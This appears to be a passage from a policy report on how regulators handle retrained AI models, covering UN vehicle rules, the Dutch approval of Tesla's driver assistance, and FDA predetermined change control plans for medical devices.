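Suppose a car's emergency brake uses a learned detector to find pedestrians in camera images, and the car stopped for a dummy pedestrian in all 30 of its approval tests. The maker then retrains the detector and considers three possible updates.

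| Update | Maker's assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New weights only, and the car passes the same 30 tests | No approved function or parameter has changed | The maker records this and releases the update, and the R152SWIN stays the same |
| New weights, and the brake now works up to 80 km/h instead of 60 | The approval documents give the wrong speed | The maker applies for an extension, and the R152SWIN changes |
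| New weights, and the car now also steers around pedestrians | The function is new, and steering comes under a different regulation, R79 | The maker probably needs a new approval for the steering function |

Most retraining resembles the case in the first row of the table, where the outcome depends on whether the old test results still "cover the vehicle after modification". The wording allows two readings. On a strict reading, the results do not cover the retrained vehicle, because the tested system had different weights, and the maker would have to go to the authority almost nine times a year. On a looser reading, the results cover any version that performs as the approval documents describe, so the maker might never have to go.

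The looser reading is more practical, but it relies heavily on a few tests. Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and a retrained detector could pass all of them while missing pedestrians that the old one found. A careful maker would test much more. R156 requires the maker to confirm that each update has passed verification and validation, and to show that its methods are appropriate, but it does not set a pass mark.

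The example also shows a limit of the RXSWIN. Two cars with the same R152SWIN can run models with different weights if the maker decided that retraining did not affect the approval. After a crash, an authority could find out which model was in the car, but it would need the maker's register as well as the identifier.

### Cars already on the road

Type approval was developed for new cars, and applying it to cars that people already own has been difficult. In slides, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed national registration laws among the open points because they needed to allow updates that affect an approval after a car is registered. Countries were still working out the administration in November 2025, when an action plan called for a numbering system to track approvals that makers extend because of software updates. The plan is summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue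 of UN vehicle documents.

A carmaker that stopped building a model in 2025 might want to retrain its detector in 2028, when the rules for new cars are stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan, covering 13 regulations, to let makers hold separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones without repeating tests unnecessarily. An earlier version would also have let a maker extend an approval after production had ended.

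GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted changes to R156, the regulation on software identification and updates, in September 2026. By then R156 had been in force for more than five and a half years.

### Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart

The June 2026 rules for automated driving, which do not cover driver assistance, come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on R185 and supported it unanimously,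 and that 13 countries voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement.

Both require the maker to have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and to present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told other governments in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

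The maker still has to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A late amendment to GTR 26 requires it to document the purpose and limits of each simulation tool (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Draft guidance from May 2026 lets assessors base their own test scenarios on the claims in the safety case and go beyond the operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs), which is a useful check on a maker that has tested only what it expects to pass.

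An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance, makers should explain how they determine and apply this standard (GlobalAutoRegs). Much therefore depends on the maker's own choices, as with UL 4600, although a government authority now reviews those choices under R185.

After the vehicle goes on sale, its maker must monitor its performance and report certain events. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators for this purpose, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good score for recognising dangerous moments, but near misses may still be a poor guide to deaths.

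### What the new rules mean for retraining

R156 applies to any car that permits software updates, so a maker with an R185 approval must still check whether a retrained model affects that approval. Retraining makes some of the evidence in the safety case out of date, which makes the strict reading harder to avoid. If the safety case is among the documents behind the approval, almost any retraining could mean changing those documents. On the looser reading, the maker would update its safety case and go to the authority only if a claim no longer held.

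The drafting group has not settled where the line should be. In May 2026, a month before the vote, it put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of topics for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Other drafting papers are also written for a fixed design. Under one proposal for the guidance, if a vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) helps to cause a crash during testing, the maker should show before approval how it has dealt with the causes in the "final ADS". That phrase suits a braking controller better than a model the maker will replace within weeks.

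Some countries that use GTR 26 have no type approvals to extend. Under American self-certification, a manufacturer would decide for itself whether a retrained model still complied. A late amendment to GTR 26 replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph.

### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on when the rules enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected timing as "in roughly one month", but GRVA's secretary, Francois Guichard, told the news agency AFP that they would take effect in January 2027.

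The formal notice supports Guichard. On July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that R185 would be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months, and would enter into force on the day of its adoption. R185 will therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. The one-month figure may have come from the five-week gap between the vote and the notice. A country can also notify the UN that it will not apply R185 from the date it enters into force.

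The notice does not cover GTR 26, which has no common date for taking effect in national law. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must put it through its own rule-making procedure, and may decide not to adopt it. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft in January, including on how it might relate to future American rules. The agency has since started to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

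### Whether a retrained model needs re-approval

Governments have disagreed about AI in vehicles since at least 2021. Russia argued that AI was simply software, so UN regulations should not contain design requirements for it. It also thought the performance of AI systems could not be verified and that an audit could deal with the risks. The European suppliers' association CLEPA disputed that verification was impossible, pointing to black-box testing and statistical methods (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021)). It was more concerned about cars that keep learning individually after sale.

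In June 2024, WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations, published guidance on AI. It recommends that updates to AI functions not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). The text began as a draft resolution, but GRVA downgraded it to guidance because it was not yet mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it at that stage because it would change with the technology. The carmakers' association OICA wanted it endorsed to provide a first foundation.

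The recommendation leaves room for argument about what counts as significant. A retrained pedestrian detector has the same function as before, so a maker could say that nothing significant has changed. An authority could reply that the change is significant because the detector now misses different pedestrians.

The Netherlands, whose vehicle authority has also approved Tesla's driver assistance, proposed a different approach in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes a presentation on an "AI Management System", which authorities would audit alongside a maker's existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. The proposal draws on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Authorities would not need special AI tests for each product or a new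 approval for each model update.

Auditing a maker's update process has practical advantages over re-approving each version of a model. An authority that had to re-approve a model every six weeks would either delay releases or check each version superficially, and it would learn little about a neural network from a few track tests. Auditors who examine how a maker selects data, compares versions and decides to release them could find a weakness that affects every later update. The approach would also work for many kinds of model, so the rules would need revising less often.

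The argument for renewed certification is that someone independent of the maker should check the update. A maker in a hurry may wrongly judge an update insignificant, and an audit every few years may not catch the mistake in time. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because the 1958 agreement requires a country to accept cars that another country has approved. Under the Dutch proposal, those cars might run a model that no authority had examined. Several governments already oppose automatic recognition of each other's management system certificates (GlobalAutoRegs). Germany has reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified a maker's management system and another approved the vehicle. Such problems would matter more if authorities relied more heavily on the certificates.

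Authorities also have to be able to carry out the audits. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in 2025, they wrote that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how makers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). WP.29 set up the group, which planned to finish its first tasks within a year but needed longer. In March 2026, Sweden's representative said that authorities would eventually need clearer instructions on how to assess AI. The Dutch system could provide that frame of reference, but until auditors have experience with it, nobody can know how reliably they would spot a poor retraining process.

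Papers from the AI group acknowledge these risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 draft, current rules may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI. Britain proposed adding several organisational failures to the group's catalogue of risks, including poor change management, development and testing teams that are not independent, and safety processes that get worse over time. An AI management system is supposed to prevent these failures, so an auditor would need evidence that it does, such as the maker's record with earlier updates.

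The two positions are closer than they look. The 2024 guidance requires renewed certification only for significant modifications, and an audited change control process could identify them. The remaining dispute is whether the maker alone should decide which modifications are significant. The authority could agree a threshold in advance, such as a maximum number of new errors on a test set that the maker does not control. This would allow most updates through without delay and without leaving the decision to the maker.

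Britain has put forward initial ideas for approving a driving system as a separate unit that several vehicle types could use. This would also make re-approval less burdensome, because the same system would not have to be assessed repeatedly. However, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

### When one model does all the driving

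End-to-end systems, in which a single model performs the whole driving task, make any threshold harder to set. Japan asked for work on them in a paper for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the advantages Japan sees are flexible responses to traffic and lower costs because the car depends less on detailed maps. But the model's decisions are hard to inspect and its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, so investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggested identifying the issues first, then discussing whether these systems need their own rules, and only then amending the regulations. It did not propose specific requirements.

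R156 requires the manufacturer to identify which systems an update affects. A manufacturer that retrains a separate pedestrian detector can at least argue that the route planner and brake controller are unchanged. But retraining an end-to-end model may change every driving decision, so a threshold based on which components an update touches would either cover every update or be useless. The threshold would have to be based on behaviour, such as how the old and new versions act in the same scenarios. The old version's failures would be harder to use in this comparison if nobody could explain or reproduce them.

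End-to-end systems and update thresholds are on the agenda for the second phase of the UN's work on automated driving. The group responsible is due to hold its first session in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, and must deliver draft proposals by GRVA's January 2029 session. R185 is expected to enter into force about a year after GRVA approved it. On the same timetable, a rule on thresholds would take effect in early 2030.

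## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

Until the UN agrees on a threshold, national authorities have to decide case by case how much an update may change a driving system they have approved. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has had to do this since April 10, 2026, when it became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. The system uses a neural network to steer, brake and accelerate the car on almost any road. Despite its name, it is driver assistance, so the UN's new rules on automated driving do not apply. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately, and they are legally responsible for what the car does.

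### A regulation and an exemption from it

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers systems that can steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. It requires measures against overreliance, including visual, audio and haptic warnings. Manufacturers must also report safety-critical incidents and report on performance at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026).

FSD Supervised does not fully comply with R171. One reason Tesla gives in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for the approval, is that its network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which the company considers incompatible with rules written for deterministic software. The same reason would apply to many learned systems. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), similarly says some of the exemptions are needed because current law does not fully fit an end-to-end system.

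Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on highways and on other roads. It would not have to ask drivers to hold the wheel as long as it could monitor them visually. The third would let it start a manoeuvre even if it had just warned the driver to pay attention. The other two would let it corner harder than R171 allows and exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

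Such exemptions are based on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's type-approval law. A maker whose technology conflicts with existing rules can still get approval if it shows that the technology is at least as safe and as clean as the rules require. The approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that granted it, though other EU countries may recognise it. For the approval to apply across the EU, the European Commission must authorise it after a vote by member states. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, explains that Article 40 then requires the Commission to update the underlying regulation to accommodate the technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which any maker could use the technology.

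Article 39 therefore lets regulators approve a product before the rules cover it. But a maker that retrains its model every six weeks would release about 17 versions in those two years, and the evidence of equivalent safety comes from versions that preceded them.

### What RDW tested

RDW's assessment lasted more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system and compared it with data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

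Comparing Teslas with Teslas is sensible, because the two groups have similar brakes, sensors and emergency systems. Differences between the drivers are a bigger problem for the comparison. The data on FSD Supervised came from test vehicles, and Tesla describes its European test fleet as an engineering fleet. Its drivers were probably more alert than ordinary owners, which matters a great deal because the system relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

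RDW has published its conclusion but not the results of its test runs, and it says commercially sensitive information limits what it can release. Its description of the system also became more cautious, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that it attributed to the system. It also reports that in six European cities, the cars passed more than 99% of over 230,000 short tests, each involving something like a traffic light or a crosswalk, with no safety-critical events. But most of Tesla's collision data come from North America, where it reports that cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on.

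Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners switch the system on mainly when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is. Tesla reports the figures by road type and by quarter but not by software version, so they cannot show whether a particular update made the system less safe.

In June 2026, Reuters reported that independent researchers considered the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). After the minister appeared in parliament, RDW emphasised that its comparison used European driving.

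RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had said that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. This is a reasonable answer to critics who point to American crashes, but it also weakens Tesla's American safety record as evidence for Europe. The safety case for the version approved in the Netherlands therefore has to rest mainly on European data, of which there is much less.

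### What the evidence can show about a later version

RDW or Tesla could run the same test routes with each new version, which would catch many old mistakes that had come back. But the pass rate alone would not be enough. Tesla's cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so they failed about 77. A retrained model could fail 77 different tests and get the same score.

RDW has more data from customers' driving than from the tests. It said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car, and RDW did not say whether the system was on for the whole distance. If it was, and "relevant incidents" included every injury, the zero-failure bound would put the injury rate at no more than about a quarter of the American rate for human drivers. The same bound is about 18 times the American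 death rate, so the record provides almost no evidence about deaths.

RDW repeated in November that no relevant incident had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This does not mean there were no incidents, as RDW may define "relevant" narrowly. In April, drivers had already posted videos of the system crossing solid lane markings on Dutch roads.

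For now, RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. With a new version every six weeks, a yearly report would cover eight or nine versions and a monthly one usually no more than two. If the Dutch fleet kept driving as much as it did in those first two months, it would take under three weeks to cover enough distance to compare one version's injury rate with that of human drivers in the United States. Comparing death rates would take more than three years. Monthly reports are therefore an improvement, provided that Tesla breaks the figures down by software version.

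All of these figures measure the driver and the system together. Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's main means of managing risk, so an update can change the risk by changing how drivers behave. ETSC argues that people supervise a system less well the more capable it appears. Suppose one version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and drivers fail to correct one mistake in 1,000, which leaves one uncorrected mistake per million km. If the next version makes a mistake only every 5,000 km, but drivers have relaxed and miss one in 100, there will be one uncorrected mistake every 500,000 km, twice the earlier rate.

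Repeating the track tests would not reveal this. Drivers may take months to become complacent, and by then Tesla may have replaced the software version that made them so. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after days, weeks and months of use. Driver monitoring reduces the risk, and the European version monitors drivers more strictly than the American one. It is less clear whether eye tracking can distinguish a driver who is ready to act from one who is only looking at the road.

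### Changes since the approval

On November 3, 2026, RDW announced that it had approved several changes Tesla had requested. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the speed offset, the margin by which a driver can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

Tesla had defended the larger margin as a way to cope with misread speed limits and faster traffic, but the margin also made deliberate speeding easy. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla and the German transport ministry agreed on the 10% figure in talks that began in September. The ministry also considered the old name misleading.

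RDW found that the changes would not harm the way the system works or cause unexpected effects, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. RDW concluded that the original approval still applied under the same conditions and that the approval documents needed no amendment. It then informed the nine other EU countries that had recognised its approval.

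RDW examined this update in advance but did not extend the approval. The decision was easy because a lower speed margin mostly restricts what the car can do. The update also resets the offset to zero every time the car starts. Neither change requires retraining the model, and an engineer can predict the effects of both. Retraining could change how the car behaves at thousands of junctions without changing the name, the speed margin or any other documented feature.

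Much less is public about such updates. RDW's head of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters in April that Tesla must check any significant software update to the system with RDW beforehand (Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026)). He did not define "significant" in the interview. Under R156, the UN regulation on software updates, the maker is the first to judge how an update affects an approval.

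Tesla sent new software to Dutch cars between the two announcements. Teslascope's *Update Rollout*, a log from a site that tracks Tesla software, records installations in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Lithuania on September 1 and 2. Most of these cars already had version 2026.27.100.1, while one Belgian car still had 2026.21.300. The release included the fix for a European recall unrelated to driver assistance. The log does not show whether Tesla had changed the driving model, and owners would have no easy way to find out.

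RDW could largely fix this without revealing trade secrets. For each release, it could state whether the driving model changed, whether RDW checked it in advance, and which tests Tesla repeated.

### Updates in the United States and China

American self-certification lets Tesla release a new version of its driver assistance without asking a regulator first, and Tesla can often carry out a recall with another over-the-air update. When ETSC wrote about the Dutch approval in April, NHTSA had two open investigations into the American version. One concerned traffic violations such as running red lights, and the other concerned the system's failure to detect or warn of degraded cameras.

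The American approach gets repairs to drivers quickly and produces a lot of data. Tesla says people have driven 6.5 billion miles worldwide with the system. But an investigation can easily continue after the software version that prompted it has been replaced. In Europe, RDW can stop a significant update before release, as long as Tesla recognises that the update is significant.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out. This gives the authorities notice of an update, but they still need the time and expertise to judge a retrained model. Tesla began sending its software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026, after regulatory hurdles delayed its plans.

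### The EU-wide decision

The member states' committee on motor vehicles meets on December 15, 2026, and may vote on the Dutch approval. Traficom had expected a vote in October. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By late November, 11 countries besides the Netherlands had accepted the system nationally, but most of the early adopters were small countries. Germany and Italy have said they support EU-wide approval. France, long one of the strongest critics, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout on French roads.

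According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), if the countries reject the proposal, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months. RDW wants the approval to apply everywhere. Van Nieuwenhoven told Reuters in April that a system fit for Dutch roads was also fit for the rest of Europe. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects approval this month.

The Commission is preparing a draft decision, but Jakobi describes a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on November 10. The restrictions now include a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h and earlier warnings to inattentive drivers. The countries will therefore vote on a system that differs from the one RDW approved in April. The known differences make the system more cautious,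 which is a good reason to accept them without repeating 18 months of tests, but that reason would not apply to a retrained model.

ETSC wanted the Commission to hold a public debate before any vote. Its main objection is that a committee meeting in private could make hands-off driving in cities the European norm, going beyond even the next planned amendments to R171. In a June letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered its questions about safety. Finland examined the system itself, looking at icy roads, overtaking on bends and how easily a driver can grab a moving steering wheel, and recognised the approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

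ETSC also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the regulator. If a later version of the model drives worse than the one RDW tested, detecting the decline will fall mainly to Tesla, which trained the model, and to RDW, which approved the system.

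## Medical devices and aircraft

RDW had to judge Tesla's changes after it had approved the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can judge some changes beforehand. When it authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking further authorisation. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have so far concentrated on learned models that stay fixed once they enter service.

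### From new submissions to advance approval

The FDA usually requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model is often such a change, because the device's effectiveness depends largely on the model's accuracy. A company that wanted to retrain its model monthly could therefore have to file a new submission each time.

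The FDA proposed a way round this in a discussion paper in April 2019. It authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In December 2022, Congress gave the practice a specific legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the section covers every type of device and that plans are optional. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares these plans with a similar exception in EU law for changes that a provider has defined in advance.

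The FDA issued detailed advice for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and reissued it in August 2025. The advice is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised change control plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, Section 515C requires the new device to be equivalent to the version the FDA examined, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a competitor could base its case on a version that no regulator had examined.

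### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional scanners, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

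The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it.

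In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol's tests control the risks. It also has to consider the changes together. Retraining a model and adding a new scanner might each be harmless, for example, but the retrained model might do badly on the new scanner's images.

A plan can even cover a device whose software updates itself in use. The FDA says it will consider such plans, advises manufacturers to limit what the software may change, and encourages them to discuss the idea with the agency first.

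### A classifier that its maker retrains

In an invented example, a program looks at photographs of the retina and flags signs of diabetic eye damage so that the patient sees a specialist. In its authorisation tests, it flagged 460 of the 500 photographs that showed damage, a sensitivity of 92%. It correctly left 880 of the 1,000 photographs without damage unflagged, a specificity of 88%.

The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with the camera models named in the plan and labelled by three eye specialists. Each retrained version is tested on the same 1,500 photographs, which come from clinics that supply no training data. To be released, it must reach at least 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and score no more than two percentage points below the last released version on either measure.

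| Retrained version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% | Released |
| 2 | 96% | 82% | Rejected, because specificity is below the minimum |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | Rejected, because it is three points less sensitive than version 1 |
| 4 | 94% | 89% | Released |

Version 2 finds the most patients, but it would send 50% more healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. The manufacturer has to record the failure, and clinics keep using version 1. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. Lowering the minimum to 80% would change the plan, which normally requires a new submission.

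Version 3 meets both minimums and fails only the comparison with version 1. The fixed minimums are just as necessary, because if the manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates could each lose two points, leaving the device ten points worse than the one the FDA authorised.

Even version 4 could harm some patients. It misses 30 of the 500 damaged eyes, and in the worst case version 1 had found all 30. The FDA sets no limit on such negative flips, but it asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patients' data on the updated model and tell people if the results differ in a way that matters clinically.

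Repeated testing on the same test set may also let an inadequate version pass by luck. Suppose the first ten retrained versions all have a true sensitivity of 88%. Each has about a 9% chance of reaching 90% on 500 photographs. If the results were independent, there would be a more than 60% chance that at least one version passed. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse a test set how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but it sets no maximum number of attempts. A plan could require fresh test cases after a few failures.

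### An update to a lung classifier

One device with a plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026).

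The update went beyond retraining, because the developers added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They kept the first version for patients whose details are missing. They had to show that the new version's sensitivity was above 30% and its specificity above 80%, and that each was less than ten points below the first version's.

Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, each increase representing three more patients classified correctly. The versions disagreed on ten patients, so the second must have corrected eight of the first's mistakes and made two new ones. This rate of new mistakes, or negative flips, is much lower than in the image-classifier experiments by Yan and colleagues.

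The result is good but modest, and the improvement could be due to chance. The plan would have allowed a noticeable decline, since ten points of sensitivity is about eight of the 83 patients. The developers also tested the new version on the same 300 patients as the first, which makes the comparison between versions precise but is weaker evidence of how the new version will perform elsewhere, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the plan avoided a new clinical study and could save years, but the paper describes only one update to a device authorised about two years earlier.

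### Changes that a plan does not cover

A changed device must keep its intended use and normally the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. In one hypothetical example from the FDA, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms and discovers that the new model can also predict a crisis before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, skin-lesion software may be extended to more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a thermographic camera. A version for patients instead of doctors is also outside the plan, because it creates risks the plan does not address.

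A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. The new model needs a new submission, however well it performs.

These limits arise because the FDA approves changes before anyone has made them. It can judge in advance a test of whether a new model finds more diseased retinas, but not an ability that nobody has thought of. So plans suit steady improvement at a known task much better than the discovery of new uses.

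### Few manufacturers have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, used FDA databases to count these plans. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The 5.4% figure is a better measure of how willing manufacturers have been to use plans than the share of all AI devices the FDA has ever authorised, which is about 3%. That all-time total of roughly 1,450 devices goes back to 1995, long before plans existed, and the study leaves out any plans from before 2023.

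The researchers also checked whether four parts of each plan were public: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and an explanation of how the manufacturer would notify users. Ninety percent of the plans had a public list of changes, 83% had a public protocol, and 72% had all four parts. That is fairly good coverage, though a public summary can mention a protocol without giving the thresholds. Among plans that explained how users would hear of a change, 70% relied at least partly on new labelling or instructions, which a busy doctor might not reread, and only a third used a notice in the software itself.

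The count does not show how often manufacturers have used their plans. Manufacturers document each update in their own quality records and do not need to send it to the FDA for review. The agency expects a summary of past updates only when the manufacturer makes another submission. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many retrained versions failed their tests, or whether the ones that passed worked well in hospitals.

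Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main explanation. Timing may have contributed, since the final guidance appeared two years into the three-year study period. Some manufacturers may also not plan to retrain.

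The rules themselves give other manufacturers reasons to hesitate over submitting a plan. A manufacturer has to work out its tests before it knows what the next model will look like, and faces legal consequences if it then departs from them. If reviewers find problems with the plan that the manufacturer can't resolve, the FDA may authorise the device once the plan is withdrawn, so a company in a hurry to start selling can drop it. Nobody has measured how much these reasons affect manufacturers' decisions.

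### When a supplier changes the model

Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan because many medical devices that use it would be built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and may update at any time. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. As of June, the Congressional Research Service knew of no such device that the agency had authorised.

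According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling changes include predetermined plans and range from keeping internal records to getting FDA permission for each change. The FDA also asked how a manufacturer should detect changes in another company's model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

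A manufacturer can't list changes to a supplier's foundation model in advance if it doesn't know what they will be. It could commit to tests that the device must pass before the manufacturer switches to a new model. That would work only if the supplier kept the old model available during the tests.

The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the agency will readily do this, because it has been reluctant to in the past. Lenz also notes that current quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Regular monitoring would help with this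 drift, while an approved list of changes could not.

Comments closed on October 19. The paper does not change any policy, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Learned and learning systems in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls an AI system "learned" if it finishes learning before it enters service and "learning" if it keeps adapting in use. The FAA avoids the terms "offline" and "online" learning because people might think "online" meant over the internet.

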